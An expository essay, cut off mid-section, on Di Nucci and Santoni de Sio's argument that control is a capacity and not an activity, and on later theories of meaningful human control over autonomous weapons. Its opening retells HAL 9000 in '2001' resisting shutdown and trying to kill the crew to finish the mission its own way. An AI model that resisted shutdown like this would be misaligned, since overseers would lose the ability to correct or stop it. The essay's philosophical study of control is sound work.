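# Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio on the Fear of Robots and the Ideal of Direct Control

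## The essay's main argument: control is a capacity, not an activity

*Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), by Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, is a philosophical essay about the fear of automation. It appeared in *Roboethics in Film*, a collection that grew out of a February 2014 workshop in Munich on how films portray robots and androids. The workshop was part of RoboLaw, a European research project on law, ethics and robotics. According to *Roboethics in film* (2014), RoboLaw's notice of the book, Western culture seems to have a "Frankenstein syndrome", in which guilt leads people to distrust the artificial beings they make.

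Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio examine one reason for such distrust, the idea that nobody controls a machine that nobody is steering. They use "direct control" to mean consciously steering a task or watching over it while it goes on. In the first half of the essay, they argue that its absence "is not, in principle, a reason to be afraid of machines". They think the difficult job that remains is finding out where safe delegation ends, and they begin it in the second half.

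Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio open with the example of HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the first part of the film HAL is an ideal colleague. It is fast, reliable and pleasant to talk to, and it saves a great deal of human labour. Then it malfunctions. When the astronauts decide to switch it off, HAL fights them for the ship and tries to kill them all so that it can finish the mission in its own way. The two writers use HAL to illustrate how people feel about handing tasks to machines in general, which is that they are keen on the help but afraid of where it leads.

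Philosophers are split in the same way over war robots. One side expects robots to make military operations more effective, keep soldiers off the battlefield and perhaps spare civilians. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* (2017), Di Nucci describes advocates of drones as crediting them with unprecedented precision and drastic cuts in collateral damage. The other side is repelled by the idea of leaving killing to a machine at all, and part of its objection concerns responsibility. In *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), a collection they edited, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci summarise the philosopher Robert Sparrow's version of this objection, which is that a commander cannot answer for everything an autonomous machine does, because the commander's orders do not determine its actions.

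### Acting well without paying attention

Di Nucci came to robots from the philosophy of action, which asks what distinguishes the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. A standard answer, due to Donald Davidson, explains an intentional action by the belief and desire that caused it. In *Mindlessness*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that this answer fits badly with the many things people do from habit or skill without thinking. He says these actions are still free, and mostly intentional and rational.

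Di Nucci's most striking evidence is a pair of golf experiments by the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues. In one, golfers had either at most three seconds for each putt or unlimited time. Novices did worse when hurried, while experts did better. In the other, golfers either attended to their swing or counted tones from a tape recorder while they putted. Attending to the swing helped novices and hurt experts. Di Nucci takes the results to show that a person's history and training determine whether thinking about a task helps. Most adults, for example, are experts at walking downstairs, and they are more likely to stumble if they look at each step.

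The essay takes its illustration from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle observed that adults walking on a pavement do not mind their steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind does. The mountaineer thinks about what he is doing, saves his strength, tests the ground and stands ready for an emergency. Ryle was contrasting blind habit with skill, which fits a little awkwardly with an essay that treats expert skill as the model of not needing to think about what one is doing. But Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio use the example only to show that control does not require the mountaineer's exceptional vigilance. Nobody would say that a person walking on the pavement without it has lost control of her legs.

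### From walking to machines

The argument that takes them from pavements to robots has four premises:

1. Control is a capacity. A person can have it without exercising it at the moment.
2. Delegation means handing the controlling of a task to something else, whether a habit, another person or a machine. It gives up the activity of controlling, meaning the steering or monitoring, and does not thereby give up the capacity.
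3. What matters is overall control, the control that a person keeps over the whole practice or system after delegating part of it.
4. It makes no difference in kind whether the task goes to one's own body or to an external device.

If all four hold, a machine that nobody is directly controlling may still be under someone's control, so the lack of direct control is not in itself a reason for fear.

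Many readers will object to the fourth premise. A drone can short-circuit and fly off in a way that a habit of walking cannot, and people seem to know their own bodies in a way they don't know any machine. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply that the line between body and device is hard to draw for someone like Neil Harbisson, an artist with an implant in his skull that turns colours into sound. They add that bodies malfunction too, perhaps less predictably than machines, since nobody designed them, and that people are often ignorant of what moves them, as Freudian slips suggest. They also cite priming experiments in which words about old age made participants walk more slowly without noticing why, but they rely on these only conditionally because of the controversy over replications.

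The replies show that people's control over themselves is less transparent than it feels. But one difference between controlling oneself and controlling a machine remains, and it draws on a point Di Nucci makes in *Mindlessness*. In ordinary cases of habit and skill, the agent can turn her attention back to what she is doing at will and without outside help. A walker who meets ice, for example, starts minding her steps. A machine lets its user do the same only if someone has built it to.

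### Watching without control, and control without watching

Two of the essay's examples distinguish the activity of controlling from having control. A security guard watches the entrance of a bank all night and learns in the morning that robbers got in from underneath during her shift. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that she was controlling all night but had no real control. Similarly, a person who cannot play tennis will not control the shot, however hard they stare at the incoming ball and concentrate on their arm.

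The tennis example is clearer than the guard example because the novice attends to exactly the thing they are trying to control and fails for lack of skill. The guard may have had good control of the entrance, but the bank had another way in. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio grant that the intuition is debatable. In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) calls control more robust the wider the range of circumstances in which a person would keep it. The guard's control over the money covered only burglars who came through the entrance.

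Both examples show only that controlling is not enough for control. The argument about robots depends on a different claim, that a person can have control without controlling, which Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio support with the example of ordinary walking. A competent walker's control over her steps consists in her mastery of walking, and she performs no extra act of supervising them.

That seems right about the walker, but something is still adjusting her balance and placing her feet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also treats control as an ability, that of setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, but argues that any such ability needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On that account the activity never stops but moves from the person's attention to her nervous system or, in other cases, to a device. The essay's talk of "out-sourcing"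 implies the same. So the first premise holds in the form the argument requires, which is that a person can have control without doing the controlling, provided that whatever does it does it well and she can still intervene.

One of Di Nucci's own examples shows a drawback of the capacity view. A driver means to take their partner to the airport, but reaches the stretch of road they drive every morning and turns off towards work. Nothing prevented the driver from taking the correct turn, so the capacity view fairly describes them as in control of the car all along, but the partner still misses the flight. A person can therefore have control without getting the result they intended, and this difference also matters when machines do the work.

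### The office lights

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio try out their idea of overall control on a simple machine, the lighting in a university corridor. The lights come on automatically when someone walks in, so members of the department no longer flip a switch or check whether the lights are on.

For Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, whether the department's members still control the lights depends on who can undo the arrangement. Suppose the department chose automatic lighting at a meeting and could call another to reverse the choice. Then its members have control, because they belong to a decision procedure that can change the system. Suppose instead that university administrators installed the same lights and the department has no influence on the matter. Then its members have no control, even if they like the lights or find them useful.

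The case of a visitor who reasonably objects to the lights, say because a more efficient system exists, helps support the first verdict. It would be a poor answer to tell her that the department can do nothing because the corridor has no off switch. Someone ought to offer to raise her objection at the next meeting. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio admit in a footnote that this intuition depends partly on everyone's being content with the lights as they are. They also allow that the standard for control may vary with the context, and for military robots they ask for a shut-down button as well.

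Chin and colleagues say more generally that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The department has lost control of this bulb at this moment but kept control of its lighting policy. Similarly, HAL already does much of the crew's work in the first part of the film, when all is well. When HAL turns on the astronauts, they stand to lose the power to take the ship back.

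A right to vote can give little control, though. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support decisions in organisations, draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager may keep the right to sign off while a system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs largely determines the decision. The same could happen with the department's lights if only the supplier knows what the sensors cost to run or remove, because the supplier would then largely determine the outcome of the vote.

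The example of the department's lights has a similar gap concerning what the department needs to know. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat a public body's use of AI as delegation and ask whether anyone can understand the decisions, reverse the delegation and challenge the outcomes. The department can reverse its delegation at a meeting, where the visitor's complaint can also be heard. Nobody asks whether the department understands its lights, since anyone can understand a motion sensor. Access to a meeting would be too weak a test of control over a machine whose owners cannot follow what it does.

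### Whether delegation adds control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio consider a weaker claim, that handing over the activity of controlling need not leave people with less control, and a stronger one, that it may leave them with more. They don't choose between the two, because either is enough to answer someone who rejects a technology on the ground that it takes control away.

The case for the stronger claim rests on competence. People stop attending to a tennis stroke when, and because, they have become good at it, so they have more control while doing less controlling. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the corridor lights likewise give the department more control over its energy consumption, because they make up for laziness and forgetfulness. But the tennis player improves first and stops attending afterwards, whereas the people in the department did not get better at anything and instead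 bought a sensor that switches lights more reliably than they do.

The essay's verdict on the administrators implies that a better result is not the same as more control, since their lights save exactly as much electricity but the department has no control over them. A better candidate for the added control is the department's new power to get what it decides on. When it relied on forgetful staff to use switches, it could decide to stop wasting energy and still fail. Sensors let it succeed, and it can choose a different goal next year. That is a real gain in control on Chin and colleagues' definition, which includes both setting goals and reliably achieving them.

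Fully automatic lights also take away a capacity as well as an activity. Anyone in the corridor could once turn the lights off for five minutes, for example to project a film on the wall, and now nobody can. The second premise therefore needs to be qualified, because handing over a task leaves the old capacity intact only where people can take the task back.

According to Nyholm, control over a thing involves at least its alignment with one's wishes, one's understanding of it, and one's ability to monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. The sensors bring the lighting closer to the department's wish to save energy, but they remove an easy way to intervene. Whether this increases or reduces control overall probably depends on what the department cares about, and there may be no single answer. The weaker claim still holds, because it is only that delegation need not reduce control,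 and sensors with a manual override would reduce it very little.

Di Nucci has since accepted the stronger claim and gone further. In *Are drones out of control?* (2016), he says that delegating control normally increases it, whether the task goes to a person or to a system. His example is his bicycle, which stands locked in a courtyard while he works. He isn't watching it, but the lock guards it better than he could. The example is good, but it may suit his claim too well, because he has the key and can unlock the bicycle himself.

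Di Nucci went on to connect machines with politics in *The Control Paradox* (2020). Innerarity (2022) takes up the parallel in *Controlling the desire for control*, likening suspicion of complicated technology to the populist wish to win back control that voters supposedly lost in a chain of delegation. Innerarity finds it reasonable to want both machines and politicians under control, but asks which kind of control would let people keep the benefits they sought by delegating.

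### What the thesis says about fear

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio deny that direct control is always the ideal. They reject the inference from "nobody is directly controlling this machine" to "there is reason to fear it", but they do not say that automation is safe. They also make the bolder claim that there is nothing to be afraid of as long as people maintain control over the whole system. Taken literally, this is false, because someone can have full control of a dangerous machine and use it badly.

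Di Nucci's own view of American drone strikes illustrates the point. In *Are drones out of control?* he says his argument is far from a defence of how states currently use drones. He objects that drones make targeted killings more acceptable to the public at home and abroad, which is a separate problem from control. The bolder claim is defensible if it means only that people who keep overall control need not fear losing it.

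Delegating a task to a machine does not show that the machine is better at it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio presume that the automatic system is better at controlling the corridor lights, asking why else anyone would delegate the task. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a department may get automatic lighting because of market pressure, whether or not it works better. They also say that people do better to keep direct control when their automatic behaviour may conflict with their own goals or be taken over by outsiders.

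## When direct control is still needed: drones, sleepwalking and hijacked behaviour

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio extend their argument from walking to war robots by comparing delegation to one's own habits with delegation to a machine. This comparison is easiest to doubt when the machine is a drone. They reply with the example of Neil Harbisson's implant, but it does little to remove the doubt. Although the implant may well blur the line between body and device, a drone flying over another continent is clearly a device.

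Their reply about self-knowledge is stronger. They argue that people learn about some of their own tendencies much as they learn about equipment. Suppose a woman reads about the experiments in which words about old age made people walk more slowly. She learns something about her own walking that she could not have noticed herself, and Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio liken this to reading a drone's user manual. She still controls her walking at least indirectly, although influences she is unaware of affect it. They conclude that control over one's own body is not different in kind from control over technology.

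### How the priming research has fared

The walking experiment comes from a 1996 article by the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues. Students unscrambled sentences and then walked down a corridor while someone timed them. For half of the students, the sentences contained words related to old age. Bargh's team ran the experiment twice, with only 30 participants each time, and reported very large effects of about 1 and 0.8 standard deviations. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen and colleagues used a larger sample and objective timing and could not reproduce the result. They then led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others fast walking. The words about old age slowed people down only when the experimenter expected slow walking.

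Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio relied on such research on the condition that it was sound, and added that little in their argument depended on it. The research now looks unlikely to be sound. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of studies in which subtle cues supposedly changed how people think or behave. Twelve of the 18 replications involving an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was almost exactly zero.

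However, Dai and colleagues' *Priming Behavior* (2023) pooled a much wider range of studies and found a moderate effect, even after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successes. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that such adjustments are imperfect. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) adds that the preregistered studies in the same collection, which researchers had planned in advance, show practically no effect. For the old-age words alone, it estimates a corrected effect of 0.42 standard deviations from tests published by 2012, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

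The analogy holds without this example, because it requires only that people are sometimes moved by things they don't notice, as habits and slips of the tongue show. But without the example, bodies and machines are less alike in one respect, since a person's habits look much safer from outsiders than a networked machine does. If priming had worked as Bargh reported, an outsider with the right words could have steered other people's behaviour without their knowledge, and human habits might have been about as open to interference as software.

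### The shut-down button

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think a department may control its corridor lights through its meetings, without an off switch, but they do not extend this view to weapons. They imagine a political leader who has access to the process that approved the use of autonomous drones but has no button to shut them down. They say she may be responsible for what the drones do but does not control them, or at least no longer does.

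The time available probably explains why a meeting is enough for the lights but not for the drone. A department that comes to dislike its lights wastes a little electricity before it next meets. A leader who learns that a drone is heading for the wrong building may have minutes. Chin and colleagues hold that control requires being able to set and reset goals and to deal with whatever gets in the way, which includes reacting in time. The leader could set a goal but could not change it soon enough to matter. A button alone would not give her control, because she would also have to learn of the mistake in time to press it.

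The example also shows that responsibility differs from control. According to Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, people can be responsible for events beyond their control if, for example, they had some control over earlier things that could reasonably be expected to lead to those events. The leader meets this condition if she could have foreseen what the drones might do. People can also control an action without being responsible for it, at least where responsibility means culpability. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child from a fire controls his action, but he is justified and not to blame.

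This suggests a partial answer to Robert Sparrow's objection about commanders and autonomous machines. On the essay's view, a commander can be responsible because they decided to deploy the machine. But this covers only what the commander could reasonably have expected. If the machine did something nobody could have foreseen, there might still be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Naming an official who will answer for a weapon also doesn't make the weapon more controllable.

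### Two reasons to keep direct control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio prefer direct control when the scripts guiding people's less than fully conscious behaviour might conflict with their general goals, or when outsiders might take over that behaviour and turn it against those people's interests. They think both considerations may, with due caution, apply to robots, including war robots.

The driver who heads for work instead of the airport is following a conflicting script, though a harmless one. The habit works perfectly but takes the car to the wrong place. A machine creates the same problem when it does what its designers intended but its users want something else. The obvious case of hijacking is a drone that an enemy has hacked.

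Paying attention is a good remedy for a conflicting script, since a driver who thinks about the route will take the correct turn. It does much less against hijacking. An operator watching a hacked drone on a screen cannot stop it without some way of taking it back, which the hacker may have disabled. Hijacking is therefore a reason for direct control in the sense of being able to intervene, and for making the machine hard to take over.

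Both risks also arise only when there is reason to expect trouble, so Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio can recommend direct control in such cases and still deny that its absence is frightening in itself.

### The case of Kenneth Parks

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede that losing direct conscious control can sometimes have very bad consequences, as in the case of Kenneth Parks. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, both of whom were asleep in bed when he arrived. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people.

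The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992) describes the strain he had been under. He had lost money betting on horses and stolen about $30,000 from his employer, who found out and fired him. His parents-in-law had supported him throughout, and he was due to have supper with them later that day to discuss his problems.

Five expert witnesses testified that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution did not contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder. The appeal concerned whether sleepwalking is a "disease of the mind", which would have required a verdict of insanity. The Supreme Court held that, on this evidence, Parks's sleepwalking was "non-insane automatism", a condition that makes an act involuntary in law and leads to a full acquittal. Two judges wanted the trial court to consider an order to keep the peace, in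 case it happened again. The majority refused, partly because the evidence showed that a recurrence was very unlikely.

Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, distinguish personal control, in which a person directs her own behaviour, from sub-personal control, which mechanisms inside her exercise. Such mechanisms let a hand follow a moving target, for example, before the person is aware that the target has moved. Levy and Bayne suggest that someone like Parks is excused because he lacks control over his own behaviour. His sub-personal mechanisms evidently still worked well enough for him to drive across town that night.

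This is a problem for the idea that control is a capacity people keep even when they are not using it. A driver on a familiar road may be thinking about dinner, but she can turn her attention back to the road when a child runs out. Parks had the ordinary adult capacity to judge what he was doing, in the sense that he had it the day before and the day after, but he could not use it while he slept. If he had control in the long-term sense, it did not protect his victims. Safe delegation therefore requires a capacity that people can use during the task, at least when the task can do serious harm before they get another chance to use it.

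### Between blame and accident

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017) return to Parks in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility* to consider moral responsibility. They agree with the acquittal but not with the legal view that Parks acted involuntarily. He pursued a goal, got through at least four sets of traffic lights and relied on knowledge particular to him, such as the way to the house, whereas a reflex or an epileptic fit merely happens to a person.

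They also discuss Neil Levy's explanation that sleepwalkers follow "action scripts", routines learned so well that they run without full awareness. Violence may begin when something interrupts the script and the sleepwalker takes the interruption for a threat. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci do not dispute this, though they think even the stabbing was too skilled and coordinated to be a reflex. If Levy is right, the danger lay less in the script than in what happened when it was interrupted and the sleepwalker was not awake to decide what to do next. Designers face a similar problem with situations that a machine's routines do not cover.

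Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci hold an agent fully to blame only if he was a full member of the moral community at the time, the behaviour was something he did, and it caused the harm in the right way. Parks plainly caused the death, but he satisfied the other two conditions only in part. He could not respond to moral reasons while asleep, although he was a competent adult before and afterwards. They call him marginally responsible, extending an idea of the philosopher David Shoemaker. Strangers should not condemn him, but his victims' family may resent him to some extent. He would be missing something if he told them it was all just very bad luck.

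Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio contrast Kenneth Parks with a drunk driver, who deserves full blame because he chose to drink and should have known what might follow. Santoni de Sio's theory of meaningful human control later includes a related idea, called tracing. For the opposite case, they invent Sam Parks, who starts sleepwalking after days of work and travel in the heat. He wanders out through an open door and bumps into an elderly passer-by, who falls and dies. Sam's part in the death is almost purely causal, whereas Kenneth's behaviour drew on his own skills and knowledge, and probably on his worries about the coming supper.

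The contrast shows that Kenneth did more than Sam, but it's less clear that it would be fairer to resent him. Neither could have foreseen what happened, and Kenneth's greater skill while sleepwalking seems a poor reason for resentment. It is easier to accept that he owes the family some response beyond being sorry, since he woke up and could give one.

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci group intelligent machines with toddlers and vicious dogs, which cannot answer for their behaviour even though people may disapprove of it. The analogy between bodies and machines therefore fails once the harm is done. A sleepwalker who attacks people can face the victims afterwards, but after a drone's attack someone other than the drone has to do so. This is a reason to settle who is responsible for a machine before delegating anything to it.

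### Di Nucci on drones in 2016

In *Are drones out of control?* (August 2016), which he wrote alone, Di Nucci considers the fear that states will hand over one task after another, because each step has obvious benefits, until they lose control over decisions about life and death. He thinks this fear misunderstands control, because delegating normally increases it. He supports this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "choosing not to choose". Someone who lets an expert choose for her has still made a choice, and she often gets a better result.

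The word "normally" matters because the two risks in the 2014 essay are exceptions to the rule. Di Nucci's example of a bicycle lock barely involves either risk. A lock has no complicated routine that could conflict with its owner's goals, and a thief who breaks it gets a bicycle rather than a weapon. The essay's example of the political leader shows a further weakness in the comparison with choice. She really did choose to delegate, but that choice does not give her control over the drones afterwards. Di Nucci's claim is more convincing for a drone with a pilot on the ground, since somebody is still steering it.

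Di Nucci's own complaint about drones is political. *Are drones out of control?* cites the Obama administration's figures for deaths in American strikes from 2009 to 2015: 2,372 to 2,581 enemy combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. The figures include some strikes by manned aircraft, and other estimates put civilian deaths as high as 800. Di Nucci assumes that many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones. He points to a May 2013 speech in which Barack Obama warned that manned operations could make Americans look like an occupying army and might set off an international crisis. Drones made it possible to kill the same targets with less political risk.

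Di Nucci says that this problem has nothing to do with control, which seems too quick. The political risk of sending soldiers helped hold governments back, and it gave voters and other countries some influence over the use of force. Chin and colleagues observe that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. A drone that gives a president more control over a strike may also weaken the public's control over the president.

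The same point is relevant to the paradox Di Nucci later described in *The Control Paradox*. He observes that people often introduce technologies to improve their control over a task, but that the same technologies then cause fears that machines will take control away. The fear is not paradoxical when some people gain control and others lose it.

### Whether control matters for its own sake

The argument so far is about control as a means of getting what people want and avoiding harm. If control had no other value, people should give up direct control whenever a machine would do better. Nyholm gives an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. A passenger who tells it to stop on a motorway could cause a major crash, so more direct control would make the car less safe.

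But Nyholm doubts that control is valuable only as a means. Many philosophers have valued self-control for its own sake, and Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth. People also admire a violinist's mastery of her instrument apart from anything it achieves. Control over another adult, by contrast, seems bad in itself. Nyholm suggests that some AI systems extend the agency of the people who use them, so that controlling the system is a form of self-control. A military unit that keeps control of its AI would therefore show a kind of virtue, and losing control of it would be a little like getting drunk and losing control of one's car.

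If a machine is like a part of oneself, as the comparison between bodies and machines suggests, then losing control over it may be a failing even when the results are good. But it doesn't follow that people should always watch their machines. The violinist whom Nyholm admires doesn't think about each finger, and a person with good self-control doesn't spend the day supervising herself. If control has value in itself, then losing it would mean losing mastery, which people can keep without constant attention.

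People can also lose control gradually. In the essay's two risks, a script or an outsider directs the behaviour. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause this. On their account, people lose control if they can no longer revise their goals, if the information they act on is distorted or late, or if the parts of a system pursue goals that no longer fit those of the whole. A commander with a working shut-down button could lose control this way if her reports arrived a little later each year, and there might be no particular day on which she lost it.

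## From delegation to meaningful human control

While Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio were looking for the limits of safe delegation, campaigners were seeking a legal limit on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. According to Wood (2026), the phrase "meaningful human control" began with Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who urged the British government to regulate these weapons and wanted such control over individual attacks. The phrase caught on, and Denmark, for example, said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. UN negotiators have since switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

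The demand for meaningful human control appealed to people with different worries. Some doubted that robots could tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Some thought it wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, and others feared a responsibility gap. But nobody had said exactly what such control was, so lawmakers did not know what to require and engineers did not know what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, his colleague at Delft University of Technology, tried to give both groups a theory they could use.

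### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that keeping a person "in the loop", so that the machine cannot act without her, may achieve very little. If her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, she may lack the information to judge what the light means and have no option but to press. Or she may be able to influence one part of an operation but not the parts that matter more morally.

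Causing the result on purpose is not enough either. An operator who deliberately launches a weapon greatly affects what happens, but she lacks meaningful control if she cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the weapon can really do. She is in much the same position as the essay's tennis novice.

There is also a legal reason. People may owe compensation merely because they caused damage, but criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a state names an officer to take the blame for a robot's mistakes and the officer lacked these, the arrangement is unfair, and courts may find it hard to enforce.

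### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the debate about free will to define the missing kind of control. Some philosophers think that people are responsible only if they have a special power to act independently of the causes that influence them. If so, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility for it, since machines have no such power. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilism suits the theory because it does not rule out delegation from the start, but someone who objects in principle to machines that kill may not accept it.

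The theory's main source is the work of two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In 1998 they argued that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This depends on the mechanism, meaning the process in her that leads to the action, and has two conditions:

1. The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Given strong reasons to act or not to act, it would recognise them and lead her to behave accordingly in a broad enough range of circumstances.
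2. The mechanism is her own. She has taken responsibility for it by seeing, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects.

A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but be unable to. Her phobia makes her unresponsive to a reason she accepts. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else put there. By contrast, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin knows that the outcome is random, so she cannot blame the coin.

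Fischer and Ravizza ask how the mechanism that actually produced an action would have behaved if the reasons had been different. Their test handles the case of Kenneth Parks better than the essay's simpler idea of a capacity, because the mechanism operating while he slept did not respond to moral reasons.

### Where the essay comes in

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes inside one person. To apply their conditions to a weapon, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat it as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. They appeal to philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that the mind can extend beyond the brain. They then say, citing the 2014 essay, that the idea of human control should also extend to artefacts and engineering systems.

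The citation is apt because the essay's fourth premise already treats bodies and devices alike. But moving from bodies to weapons raises a new difficulty. Unlike a habit, which belongs to one person, a weapon has designers, programmers, commanders and operators, and it is unclear which of them should count as the agent whose mechanism it is.

The theory has other sources besides the essay. Its structure comes from Fischer and Ravizza, and much of its detail comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that van den Hoven first conceived the approach and wrote the section on tracking and part of the one on tracing, while Santoni de Sio developed the concept and led the writing.

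The two works also relate control to responsibility differently. In the essay, a political leader without a shut-down button may be responsible for her drones but does not control them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are looking for the kind of control that makes people responsible, and neither of their conditions requires a shut-down button. If the drones respond to the right reasons and the leader understands them well enough, she may have meaningful control over them even if she cannot call them back.

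### Tracking

The tracking condition adapts the requirement of responsiveness to reasons. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings, no matter how many devices stand between those people and the result.

The term comes from Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief follows the truth. Suppose a viewer watches what she takes to be this year's Wimbledon final and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which had the same players and the same winner. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same if he had lost, so she does not know it. For a method of checking whether children are present at a target,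 tracking means that:

- if children were present, the method would report them;
- if no children were present, the method would not report any.

Good results therefore do not show that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had and the husky pictures lacked, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that identified soldiers by the kind of place where they are usually found would have the same fault, and it might perform very well until it was used in a different kind of place.

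Tracking also depends on who is using the machine. If a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds, it tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Engineers can sometimes achieve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads where it has a separate lane.

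The people whose reasons count need not be the operators. A self-driving car should obey the traffic rules that lawmakers set, even if its owner interprets them differently. The reasons also don't have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon tracks her reasons, although these are the wrong ones. So they avoid the essay's bolder claim that there is nothing to fear while people control the whole system.

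### Tracing

Tracing replaces the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. Philosophers already used tracing to explain how someone can be responsible for an act she could not control at the time. The drunk driver is again a typical example, because responsibility for the accident traces back to the driver's choice to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

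When a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back through many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose plane has a collision-avoidance system. He should find out beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't, and later cannot prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to his failure to check. But he cannot check everything himself, and if he relied on an engineer or inspector who did the job badly, responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

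The tracing condition therefore requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. Nobody then understands both things, so there is a responsibility gap.

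This requires more than access to a meeting, which was enough for control of the office lights. It also makes tracing useful before any harm occurs, because a person who understands both the machine and her own responsibility has the knowledge and the motive to prevent an accident.

### Asaro and Roorda on deciding each attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use these conditions to take a position in a dispute about autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that sound targeting procedures, such as NATO's, can be enough. Commanders who follow them, he argues, will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, that decision is culpable, and responsibility traces back to them.

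Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the general point that being in control "does not necessarily require the act of direct controlling" from close by in space and time. This is also the essay's central claim, and they use the same contrast between control and controlling, though they do not cite the essay here. So Asaro's operator is not necessary for control in principle. The example of the person who presses a button when a light comes on shows that such an operator is not always sufficient either.

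But they agree with Asaro that the robots of 2018 could not follow the reasoning that international law requires about necessity, proportionality and the difference between civilians and combatants. On a modern battlefield, a robot would also have to distinguish ordinary civilians from those who seem to have joined an armed resistance. If it started attacks there without human supervision, it would not be under meaningful human control.

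They object that Roorda assumes existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A general who follows the procedures has to judge whether the weapon can obey the law in a particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. These questions come from Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who expects autonomous weapons to add considerably to the mental demands on generals. Requiring commanders to understand all this does not ensure that they do. People who depend on computers for their decisions may also feel less responsible for the results. Roorda could accept these points and ask for better training without giving up his main claim.

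### The essay's two risks and the two conditions

The essay's two risks, conflicting scripts and hijacking, look much like failures of tracking and tracing, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not draw the comparison.

Conflicting scripts correspond closely to tracking. When habit takes a driver to work instead of the airport, the driver's behavior responds to the road but not to the reason for that day's trip.

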